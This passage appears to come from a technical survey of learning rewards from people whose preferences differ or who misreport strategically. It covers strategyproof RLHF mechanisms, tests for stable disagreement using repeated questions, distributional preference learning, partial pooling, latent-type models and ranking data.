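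Smaller losses from misleading the learner can also help keep people honest. Fickinger and colleagues consider a vote with three people and three options. Each person's values for the options add up to 1, and the option with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Suppose one of the other two people votes for your second choice and the other votes for your third. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 to you on average, while switching to your second choice makes it win. If only the winning option affects you, you gain by switching whenever your second choice is worth more than 1/3. If you also receive the option you vote for, switching loses you the difference in value between your first and second choices. With values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, you would gain about 0.07 from the change in the result but lose 0.1 from the option you receive, so you vote honestly.

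Counting all possible sets of values equally, the share that gives someone a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The first paper gives the reduction itself as 1/9, but a direct calculation of the areas agrees with the second paper, so the reduction is 2/9.)

In the two-person example, the robot doesn't discover the middle option even if both people are honest about their favourites. Fickinger and colleagues therefore design a mechanism that makes people reveal their whole ranking. People take turns choosing, and the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time that person makes it. Someone who prefers rewards sooner then has a reason to choose options in order of preference, starting with their favourite. The robot gives an option more points the earlier people choose it. At the end, it picks an option at random, with probability proportional to its points. After each round,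 there is also a small chance that the robot stops and picks any option at random.

They measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best possible total reward to the expected total the mechanism achieves. For M options, distortion grows no faster than √(M log M), regardless of the number of people. Up to an unknown constant, this bound is about 1.8 for 3 options and about 21 for 100, so the guarantee is weak when there are many options.

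All of this works only if the demonstration matters enough compared with what the robot does afterwards. By the same reasoning as in the bound on T, if the robot acts 1,000 times afterwards instead of once, people need to demonstrate 1,000 times as long. In the grid world, honesty became the strategic person's best response only when she gave her own demonstration more than about 100 times the weight of the robot's later behaviour. A person who clicks on the worse of two chatbot replies loses almost nothing, and the trained model may answer millions of people.

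### Strategyproof learning from feedback

Recent work tries to remove the incentive to lie when feedback takes little effort to give. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that under one existing method for learning from diverse people, a single strategic labeler can make the learned policy almost worthless to the group, however much data there is.

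They also prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method for k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. Suppose each of five people has a favourite option worth 1 to that person and nothing to the others, and everyone values a sixth option at 0.9. Letting one person decide is strategyproof, but that person will pick their own favourite, which gives the group an average of 0.2 instead of the 0.9 from the sixth option.

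To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use a median. Suppose five people want a shared room at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees. If the thermostat uses the average, the person who wants 22 can get it by claiming to want 32. If it uses the median, the room stays at 20 for any number above 20 that person gives, and a number below 20 would make it colder.

Their method fits a reward function to each labeler's answers and takes the median weight of each feature across labelers. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that the data still allow. Estimation errors can shift the median, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per person, so halving that gain takes four times as many answers. Each person's data must also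 cover every policy that a lie might produce, not only the best one.

The method requires records of who gave which answer and rewards that are linear in known features. It also assumes that a policy can set the average of each feature independently of the others. That assumption would fail for a chatbot if the features were length and amount of detail, which tend to rise together. If k people each give n honest answers and there are d features, the loss is at most proportional to √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and differences in how well the data cover the policies. Doubling the number of people therefore requires four times as many answers from each to keep the second term the same.

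The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks only if the two converge as more people join. They don't converge in the earlier population, where 20% gain 10 and 80% lose 1, because the median stays at −1 while the average is +1.2. Using the median protects the group against exaggeration, but it also discards information about how much the minority really cares.

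According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, every strategyproof method in effect gives each person a menu that depends only on what the others report, then chooses that person's favourite item from it. In the thermostat example, the person who wants 22 degrees has a menu from 19 to 20 and gets 20.

They study two kinds of mechanism that work this way. The first decides each question by a vote that counts only which side each person is on. The second, a random dictatorship, picks a person at random and does what that person wants. Designers can use a single model to match a random dictatorship's average effect, either exactly or as closely as they like. Both kinds are strategyproof and give people the best result if everyone agrees.

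A random dictatorship can also do very badly for the group. In the 20:80 population, it would choose the better option only 20% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can lose nearly all of the possible benefit. The loss was limited on real preference data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies. They think this is because the data had no small groups with very strong preferences opposed by a large, nearly indifferent majority. Their guarantees assume linear rewards and a known mix of questions.

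Another approach is to give accurate people more influence. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report how likely an event is, such as congestion on a road, and who want as much weight as possible in the platform's forecasts. A poorly chosen scoring rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a worker gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome (1 if the road is congested, 0 if not), 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A worker who believes the chance of congestion is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 80%.

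Hao and Duan instead reduce each worker's weight in proportion to the squared error of the report. A worker who believes there is a 60% chance that the road is congested then expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60% and 0.28 from reporting 80%. They prove that honesty is optimal and that the platform's regret compared with relying on the best worker grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The mechanism is less general because the platform has to find out later whether the road was congested, and it can't check in this way whether someone really prefers short replies.

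Payments can work for matters of taste. In the best-known scheme, Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG), each person pays for the loss their report imposes on others. If the five people with options A, B and C report values and the system maximises the total, one of the three can make A win by claiming that it is worth 10. The other four would lose 1.8 in total, so the liar would have to pay 1.8 for a gain of 0.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also mentions peer-prediction methods, which use payments to elicit honest subjective answers when nobody can observe the truth. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and VCG treats a unit of money as equally valuable to everyone.

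### Hostile feedback

Some people give feedback to do damage. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Fickinger and colleagues recount that a group of pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Even a small amount of hostile feedback can change a model for everyone, because all users share what it has learned.

Strategyproofness doesn't solve this problem, because someone who truly wants a chatbot to be offensive has no need to lie. Limiting each person's influence, as the median does, helps if few users are hostile. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had read people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive posts. This approach would also discourage people from saying honest but unpopular things.

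### How a tester could notice strategic answers

Strategic answers can look exactly like heterogeneity. In the office-supplies example, the two people's θ differ by 0.3, but their reports differ by 1 once both exaggerate. In the Borda example, all five people prefer B to C, but after the three lie, a 3:2 majority of the reports rank C above B. A tester who assumed the answers were honest would conclude that people disagree much more than they do.

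Lying can also hide real differences. Hao and Duan examine a common method that estimates each worker's reliability from how closely their answers match the consensus. Workers can gain influence by siding with the majority, and an honest person with unusual tastes would look unreliable.

Checking whether people contradict themselves helps filter out careless answers but won't expose someone who lies consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators' answers don't express real preferences, and propose ways to detect this. In two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. A consistent liar would pass such a filter and gain influence as others were removed.

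A better test is to change what people gain by lying. A tester could randomly divide people into two groups, telling one that their answers will train a shared model and the other that their answers will affect only their own assistant. Real differences in taste should be about equally large in both groups. If answers are more extreme in the first group, people in it are probably exaggerating. Some might adjust their answers out of consideration for others, but that would make the answers less extreme.

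The tester could also vary what people believe about everyone else's answers. People's honest answers about their own taste shouldn't depend on this belief, unless they want to conform. A strategic person would shift their answer away from the reported majority to offset it, or rank the majority's favourite last, as the three do with B. For a smaller sample, the tester could compare stated preferences with choices that people have to live with.

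These tests follow from the theory, and it is still unclear how often real annotators try to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite crowdworkers who get better-paid tasks by falsely claiming to own a device or belong to a group, but those workers lie for money rather than to influence a model. Tests are also harder to run on the public. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are not feasible for ordinary anonymous users. If testers can't tell which answers came from the same person, they also can't compare that person's answers under different incentives.

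## Testing whether people's rewards differ

A pooled learner's error and an agent's gain from manipulating a stranger both depend on how much people's reward functions differ. Designers can measure this difference, but usually not with their existing data, because the answers are anonymous.

### What anonymous choices can't show

Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between replies A and B, and 500 of them choose A. Three very different populations would produce this result:

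- everyone is torn, and might well choose the other reply on another day;
- half the people always choose A, and the other half always choose B;
- nobody has a preference, and people pick at random because the form demands a choice.

A designer should treat these populations differently. One reward function is good enough if everyone is ambivalent in the same way, but it can't suit two groups with opposing preferences. If nobody has a preference, the designer should ask a better question.

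Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't tell these cases apart. In their model, each person has a stable type, which sets the chances that the person prefers A, prefers B or has no preference at the moment of answering. Count these responses as +1, −1 and 0, and let m be one person's average score. Three numbers then describe the population on that question:

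- μ, the average preference, is the mean of m across people;
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across people;
- α, the missing-preference share, is how often people have no preference.

If people without a preference in effect toss a fair coin, the share of answers for A is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula. The observed share therefore fixes μ and leaves the other two free within these limits:

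α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If answers split evenly, μ = 0 and τ can be anything from 0 to 1. If they split 70:30, μ = 0.4 and τ can be anything from 0 to 0.84. Only unanimous answers determine τ. For any two populations with the same μ, a test that uses only anonymous answers will be wrong about at least one of them half the time or more, which is no better than guessing.

This result holds regardless of how choices depend on rewards. A designer who assumes a particular form of noise may be able to estimate τ from anonymous data, but the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption.

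Even the estimate of μ can be wrong if people without a preference don't choose evenly. Suppose A always appears first, 20% of people have no preference and pick whatever comes first, and the other 80% split evenly between A and B. A then gets 60% of the answers, although the average preference is zero. Shuffling the order of the replies fixes this particular problem.

### Asking the same person twice

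To measure τ, a tester asks some people the same question twice and compares two rates: how often two different people disagree, and how often one person gives two different answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that

τ = 2 × (disagreement between people − disagreement within a person).

The formula follows from the definitions. Someone with an average score of m gives two different answers with probability (1 − m²)/2, and two people picked at random disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. The second probability exceeds the average of the first across people by half the variance of m.

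| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | τ | "No preference", if the form allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Two camps, always consistent | 50% | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| Two camps, about 95% consistent | 50% | 10% | 0.8 | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The test also separates the two populations that gave a pooled learner identical data earlier. In both, two people disagree 49.7% of the time. In the population with two opposed groups, the same person changes their answer only 14.0% of the time, which gives τ = 0.71. In the uniform population, that rate is 49.7%, which gives τ = 0.

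Asking people twice doesn't reveal missing preferences, since the top and bottom rows of the table have the same two rates. A "no preference" button does reveal them, because α is the share of people who press it. But the button can't distinguish between people who are torn and two opposed camps, so a tester needs both the repeated question and the button. The tester can limit them to a small part of the survey and have everyone else answer once as usual.

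Saravanan and colleagues turn the two measurements into a rule with a threshold for each. If α is above its threshold, the designer collects richer feedback or holds off. If α is low and τ is high, the designer personalises. If both are low, the designer treats the disagreement as noise and averages it away. They simulated a set of questions in which each action was right for a third of them, and the anonymous answers looked the same in all three groups. A rule that always averages is right a third of the time. Using only repeats or only the button can be right at most two-thirds of the time, because each leaves one group undetected. Only using both reliably identified all three groups.

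A single abstain button still groups together people who like both replies equally, people who can't compare them and people who refuse to answer. Separate buttons would distinguish these groups. Offering the button both times would also show whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they favor one side when they do choose. If the same people keep abstaining and they favor one side, a learner that drops the abstentions gives that side too little weight.

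### How many answers the test needs

Saravanan and colleagues also calculate how many answers are enough to classify a whole set of questions correctly. Let Γ be the smallest distance between any question's τ or α and the threshold for it, Q the number of questions, and δ the acceptable chance of getting any of them wrong. A sufficient number of repeat pairs per question is

(32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ).

With a margin Γ of 0.1, 100 questions and δ = 5%, this is 3,200 × ln(12,000), or about 30,000 pairs per question. For the same guarantee, each question also needs about 120,000 single answers and 1,900 answers with a "no preference" button. Few projects could collect this much data.

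Yet their simulations used only 2 to 64 repeat pairs per question, along with 512 single answers. The bound requires more partly because it guarantees that the test is right about all 100 questions at once 95% of the time, whatever the population. The simulations report average accuracy, which can be high even when the test is wrong about some questions. Even with 64 pairs, the estimate for a question whose true τ is 0.02 would exceed their threshold of 0.15 roughly 15% of the time.

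Some of the simulated estimates look more precise than a single survey's would be. With 32 pairs, one estimate of τ has a standard error of up to about 0.18, but the plots at that sample size average 250 runs, or 8,000 pairs per question. The simulated people also fit the model exactly, which real people won't.

The bound is loose because its proof requires the average from the repeat pairs to be accurate to within a quarter of Γ, which multiplies the sample size by 16. If single answers are plentiful, a normal approximation reduces the requirement to about 1,100 pairs per question. For a single question, about 400 pairs are usually enough to measure τ to within 0.1.

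A designer who only wants to know whether people differ overall needs much less data. Thirty-two pairs on each of 100 questions, or 3,200 pairs in total, are enough to estimate the average τ to within about 0.035 if different people answer each question. However, small samples can introduce a bias that averaging doesn't remove. Estimating μ from only ten single answers per question and squaring it makes the estimate of τ too low by up to 0.1. Counting disagreements between pairs of different people avoids this bias.

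### What can distort the result

The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, but people remember what they said. Suppose everyone is torn, so that τ is really 0, and 40% of people repeat their first answer from memory. Only 30% then change their answer, and the formula gives τ = 0.4. To reduce this effect, testers can ask other questions in between, wait longer and shuffle the replies again before asking again. They can also vary the delay to check for it. If the estimated τ falls as the delay grows, memory was probably inflating it, although real changes of mind would also lower it.

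τ also rises when some people answer more randomly than others. Suppose everyone would prefer A on reflection, but only half the people read the replies, and the rest click at random. Two people disagree 37.5% of the time, and one person asked twice changes their answer 25% of the time on average, so τ is 0.25. This is above the threshold of 0.15, so following the rule above would mean personalising for people who all want the same thing.

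Noise alone can produce only a limited τ. If everyone prefers the same option, and noise never makes anyone choose the worse one more than half the time, every m lies on the same side of 0 and τ can't exceed |μ|(1 − |μ|). This limit is never more than 0.25, and it falls to 0 at an even split. A τ above this limit means that some people lean towards A and others towards B. With a 70:30 split, for example, the limit is 0.24, so noise alone can't produce a τ of 0.5.

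A low τ doesn't prove that people's rewards are equal. If one person values A at 5 more than B and another values it at 50 more, both will choose A almost every time. The test detects differences in which option people choose and how consistently they choose it, so it can miss the differences in intensity that made the Pell Grant matter so much to a few students. (Response times may help with those.)

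A high τ also doesn't show that people have different values. Saravanan and colleagues note that stable differences may come from how annotators interpret the task. They can also come from what annotators believe. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, someone asks who the South African president is, and one reply says Jacob Zuma while the other says Cyril Ramaphosa. An annotator who thinks Zuma is still in office will prefer the wrong reply each time they compare the two, while one who knows Ramaphosa is president will prefer the right one. Both want the correct answer, so giving each the reply they chose would serve the first annotator badly.

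People who exaggerate strategically can be just as consistent, and a manipulator who dictates everyone's answers would reduce τ to 0 no matter what people want.

### Distributional preference learning

Most existing datasets have no repeated questions. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks for signs of hidden context in ordinary comparisons. The model gives each option a spread of possible rewards instead of a single number. In the mean-and-variance version the spread is a normal distribution, and

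P(A preferred to B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version instead assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced reward values. Either way, training looks for the spreads that make the observed choices most likely.

The model can detect a divisive option because the option's wins and losses are less lopsided than its mean would suggest. Suppose a poor option has mean 0, a good one has mean 2 and a third has mean 1, all with a variance of 0.5. The third option beats the poor one 84% of the time and loses to the good one just as often. If the third option's variance were 3.5, both figures would fall to 69%. More data won't remove this variance, because it isn't uncertainty from a small sample.

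Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context in a whole dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options).

If the options' mean rewards have a variance of 3 and the average variance within options is 1, r² is 0.75, so the recorded features account for three-quarters of the variation in reward. A lower r² indicates more hidden context. In the simulation described earlier, the model correctly gave large variances to the divisive options above 0.8.

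They then tried DPL on a real dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The training data didn't record which criterion applied to each comparison.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
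| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the labels lowered r² in both versions, so DPL detected the mixture without information about it. But an r² of 0.53 came from a mixed dataset in one version and an unmixed one in the other, so designers can't interpret a single value on its own, though they can compare datasets using the same version. The experiment is also an easy case, because the people labeling the two halves followed different instructions. Differences between people following the same instructions may be much smaller.

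Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. They collected pairs of replies, one harmful and one safe, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Risk-averse scoring ranks replies by the 1% quantile of their reward, the level that the reward falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. A harmful reply with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5 scores about −2.0, while a safe reply with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 scores about −0.2, so the safe reply ranks higher despite its lower mean.

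| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

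The best version of DPL preferred harmful replies 13.4% of the time, about half the standard model's 25.1%, but scored two percentage points lower on helpfulness. The improvement came from risk aversion, since without it both versions of DPL preferred harmful replies more often than the standard model did. These figures describe how reward models score pairs of replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the scores, so the effect on a finished system could be different.

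Risk aversion works better for conflicts between helpfulness and safety than for conflicts between people's needs. In the earlier 20:80 population, the majority values A at −1, so A's 1% quantile is −1. B is worth 0 to everyone, so a risk-averse system picks B, as a pooled learner does. A chatbot trained this way would still not mention the Pell Grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count one person's inconsistency as hidden context too, so a low r² from DPL may mean that people differ or that individuals are less consistent about some options than others. The result of Saravanan and colleagues implies that collecting more anonymous answers to a question won't show which explanation is right, so DPL isn't a substitute for asking the same people twice.

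### What followed

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows a further ambiguity in the mean-and-variance version. Comparisons alone don't determine the means and variances, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

That change wouldn't affect r² or the risk-averse ranking, but other ambiguities would. Suppose 69% of answers favour A over B. A gap of 0.5 between the means and a combined standard deviation of 1 fit this perfectly. If all the spread belongs to A, its 1% quantile is 1.83 below B's and risk-averse scoring ranks B higher, but if all the spread belongs to B, it ranks A higher. With only two replies per prompt, the model's estimate of which reply is divisive has to come from other prompts. Similarly, adding 10 to the mean rewards of both replies to one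 prompt changes no predicted choice but raises the variance of the means and therefore r².

Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels for each reply, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If rewards are normally distributed, the probabilities of clearing the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation of a reply's reward. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If a reply clears the low one with probability 84% and the high one with probability 50%, its mean and standard deviation are both 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

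They report better reward models and chatbots than the alternatives on four datasets whose annotators disagreed. Most existing datasets lack such labels, so they generated them with other reward models or with language models acting as judges. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra judge rather than from a better estimate of how people differ. They also cite Frick (2025), in which mean-and-variance models performed about as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry models. DPL is best used to find replies worth a closer look, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also recommend.

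### Disagreement in real preference data

Fang and colleagues point to four recent datasets, MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in which human annotators or language models acting as judges split their votes on a substantial fraction of comparisons. Many reward models are trained only on the majority vote, which hides the split. Training on the vote shares preserves it, though a Bradley–Terry model still records a 60:40 vote only as a small gap in reward.

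Split votes by themselves are weak evidence that people's reward functions differ. Suppose everyone has the same reward function and chooses the better reply 80% of the time. Five annotators will still split on about two-thirds of the questions. To estimate τ, a tester needs to know how often people disagree with each other and how often the same person gives different answers to the same question.

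The reasons for disagreement give some indication of how much of it would persist. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) builds a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen disputed comparisons in each of two datasets. Three of its authors then classified 50 new examples from each dataset to check that they agreed about the causes. Besides personal taste, the causes include:

- **Length.** Pooled data tend to favour long replies, but individuals often disagree about how much detail they want.
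- **Format.** People differ over how a reply should be organised.
- **Background and goals.** Replies may suit different kinds of user.
- **Refusals.** Annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should refuse on safety grounds or because it lacks the ability, and about which of two refusals is better.

These disagreements look more like stable differences than lapses in attention. Someone who likes short replies today will probably like them next week, and a pooled learner will keep giving that person long ones. But an annotator might also interpret a vague request differently on another day, which would only show up if they were asked the same question again. The examples were all chosen from disputed comparisons, so they show what people disagree about but can't be used to estimate how often.

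Some differences in people's rewards never show up in their votes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a preference dataset meant for building systems that represent a wider range of people, and argues that systems can't learn certain preferences from comparisons collected in existing ways. This can happen when the replies on offer are too alike. If both replies to every prompt are long and formal, people who want something short and casual can't show it, and their votes may look the same as everyone else's. A tester who finds a τ near 0 should therefore check that the replies differed in ways people might care about.

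## Estimating rewards that vary between people

Once a test has shown stable disagreement, designers can let the reward function vary from person to person. They can estimate a known person's reward if they have many answers from that person. If the answers are anonymous, designers need additional data, such as rankings or response times, and can usually estimate only the population's average reward or how much people differ.

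### Partial pooling

Partial pooling requires several answers from each person and a record of who gave them. Suppose each answer is a noisy reading of one quantity, such as how much more someone likes short replies than long ones. The learner estimates this quantity for a person who has given n answers as

w × (her own average) + (1 − w) × (the group's average),

w = n / (n + noise variance / between-person variance).

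If the noise variance is 4 and the between-person variance is 1, w is 0.5 at 4 answers and 0.9 at 36. These are plausible values for comparison data. A Bradley–Terry answer from someone close to indifferent tells the learner about as much as a reading with noise variance 4. (If she would choose the same reply 95% of the time, the figure is about 21, so the learner takes longer to find out how strong a strong preference is.)

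| Her answers | Weight on them | Squared error, group average only | Squared error, her answers only | Squared error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The learner estimates both the noise variance and the between-person variance from the data. It estimates the noise variance from how much each person's own answers vary. If the noise variance is 4 and people's averages over 4 answers have a variance of 2, noise accounts for 4/4 = 1 of that, and the remaining 1 is the between-person variance. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual rule is to set the between-person variance to zero and pool everyone's answers.

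The errors in the table are averages over the population, and the error is larger for unusual people. Someone whose true value is 3 above the group's average gets an estimate about 1.5 above it after 4 answers. Her expected squared error is 2.5, compared with 1 if the estimate used only her own answers.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies partial pooling to PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100. The method trains one reward model on everyone's preferences. For each person, it then fits a straight line that predicts their ratings from the model's scores, and pulls the line's slope and intercept toward the population's. Raj tested the method on held-out ratings from 1,394 people with at least six ratings each.

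| Method | Typical error in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling | 23.33 |

Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.58%, but separate lines alone had already reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the improvement came from knowing who gave each rating. Accuracy in predicting which of two replies people preferred stayed at 68.34%, because a rising straight line never changes which reply has the higher score. Part of the improvement remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, since some people give higher ratings than others. The method made predictions worse for two of three Llama-type base models when the reward model was trained to score coherence.

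If one person rates every chatbot response 10 points higher than another person does, the two still want the same things from the chatbot. To capture differences in taste, designers would have to apply partial pooling to the weights people put on features such as length or formality, rather than to how they use the rating scale.

### Latent types

Partial pooling also works less well when people form separate camps. Suppose half the population has a true value of +1 and half has −1, again with a noise variance of 4. At 4 answers per person, partial pooling has an average squared error of 0.50, only slightly worse than the 0.45 of a learner that models the two camps. At 16 answers, the errors are 0.20 and 0.07, because the learner that models the camps can usually identify which one a person belongs to, while partial pooling still pulls every estimate toward 0, which is no one's true value.

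A latent-type model assumes that each person belongs to one of K types, each with its own reward function, but the data don't record who belongs to which. The usual fitting method is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Given the current reward functions, calculate the probability that each person belongs to each type.
2. Refit each type's reward function to everyone's answers, weighting each person by that probability, and update the size of each type.

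Suppose there are two equally common types of people, one that chooses the longer reply 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. Someone who chose the longer reply in three of four comparisons belongs to the first type with 94% probability. If they had made only one comparison and chosen the longer reply, the probability would be 80%.

EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next, but *Users as Annotators* notes that it is only guaranteed to converge to a stationary point, which may not be the best fit. If both types start with the same reward function, for example, everyone looks equally likely to belong to either, so the refitted reward functions are also identical and the method stays at the pooled solution. Designers therefore start from several random points and keep the best result.

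A second problem remains even if EM finds the best fit. Compare two populations answering one question:

- half the people choose A 80% of the time, and half choose it 20% of the time;
- 18% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 64% are torn.

Both populations produce the same data if each person answers up to three times. A two-type model would then fit the second population's answers perfectly, but its estimates would match the first population. Four answers per person would reveal only a small difference, with 20.6% of people choosing A all four times in the first population and 22.0% in the second. The number of types is therefore partly a guess, and a good fit doesn't confirm it.

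EM can also train chatbots directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts a language model to fit people's comparisons without first training a reward model. It treats a reply's reward as a constant times the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made that reply. An and Du describe extensions by Chidambaram and colleagues that use EM to infer people's types while training a policy for each type. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object that EM adds much complexity, has no guarantees and needs extra assumptions to make the types identifiable. The two populations above support the last objection.

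### Low-rank personal rewards

Tastes often vary along a few dimensions instead of falling into types. The simplest personal model gives each annotator their own reliability β but the same reward function. It can represent careful and careless annotators, but as long as β is positive, it assumes they all prefer the same option, so it treats someone with the opposite taste as careless.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a richer model by Lee and colleagues (2026), in which the reward that a person gets from reply y to prompt x is

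vᵀ Θ φ(x, y).

Here φ is a list of features that a language model computes for the reply, v is a list of facts about the person, and Θ is a matrix that links the two. With 4,096 features, as in one 7-billion-parameter model, and 20 facts about each person, Θ has 81,920 entries. Θ is assumed to have low rank. At rank 2, every person's reward is a mixture of the same two reward functions, and the learner estimates only about 2 × (4,096 + 20) = 8,232 numbers.

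If the two shared functions reward brevity and formality, the model can serve someone who wants short, informal replies even if nobody like her is in the data. But it can't represent a taste for humour, however many comparisons she makes. It also gives the same reward function to any two people with the same recorded facts, which is a serious weakness if those facts are poor predictors of taste. Raj tested whether six characteristics (age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English) predicted people's personal lines. Only the effect of gender survived correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in intercepts. This is evidence about how people use a rating scale, and the characteristics might predict taste better.

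A learner can instead estimate each person's v from their answers. It then needs a record of who gave which answer, and it has no estimate for a new user. The shared functions also may not correspond to values that people hold, because different functions can produce the same predictions. For example, predictions don't change if the learner doubles every v and halves Θ, or if it rotates the functions into each other and adjusts every v to match.

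### Demonstrations from several people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with multiple intentions is a latent-type model in which each type has its own reward function, and EM sorts demonstrations into types. In the earlier obstacle example, a single reward that depends only on lateral position leads the learner to predict collisions. Suppose EM starts with two types whose weights on lateral position are +0.1 and −0.1. Someone who passes on the right then has a 55% chance of belonging to the first type. Refitting raises the weights to about +0.15 and −0.15, and they keep growing in size until each type passes on one side only, so the learner stops predicting collisions even though no feature was added.

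But a single reward function that penalises the middle also fits these paths perfectly, and it implies that everyone is indifferent between left and right. One path per person isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Seeing the same person pass ten obstacles on the left is much better evidence of a type.

Multitask Bayesian IRL is the counterpart of partial pooling. It treats each person's feature weights as draws from a shared distribution, and infers the distribution and the individual weights together. Suppose one person's demonstrations suggest a weight of 3 with a standard error of 1, while weights in the population average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Her demonstrations then count for 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 20%, and the learner estimates her weight at 1.4. As in the heating example, the result depends heavily on estimating the spread between people correctly.

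Adding demonstrators doesn't always make rewards easier to identify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who share a reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. With one expert, the learner can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour. A second expert adds another unknown value per state, but the same reward function must now explain both experts, which gives one equation for each action in each state. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can be recovered, up to a constant, exactly when these equations leave one degree of freedom.

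The earlier detour costs 100 now and returns 101.01 one step later. A learner can't tell from the behaviour of a woman with a discount factor of 0.99 whether her reward function contains the detour. A man with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at about −9 and avoids it. If the two share a reward function, the learner can infer from his behaviour that hers contains the detour. If their reward functions may differ, he might avoid it because of his own tastes, so the learner knows no more about her than before.

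Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts who share a reward function is enough to identify it fully if some part of the world, such as the weather, evolves on its own. A person who enjoys rain behaves the same as one who doesn't if neither can affect whether it rains. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't affect the weather either.

### Rankings of three

Pairs from anonymous people hide which answers belong together. Consider these two noiseless populations:

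- half rank A over B over C, and half rank C over B over A;
- half rank B over A over C, and half rank C over A over B.

Suppose half of one population ranks three options A > B > C and the other half ranks them C > B > A, while a second population is split evenly between B > A > C and C > A > B. Every pair of options splits 50:50 in both populations, but full rankings distinguish them, because B is always in the middle in the first and A is always in the middle in the second. A ranking contains several comparisons by the same person, so it shows how that person's preferences go together without recording a name.

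Even when answers are noisy, rankings of three options can reveal differences between people that pairwise comparisons miss. Under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, a person picks a first choice with probability proportional to exp(reward), then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way. Suppose half the people have rewards of ln 4, ln 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half have them in reverse. Comparisons of each pair split 50:50, as they would if everybody were indifferent. But B comes second in 43% of rankings, compared with 33% under indifference.

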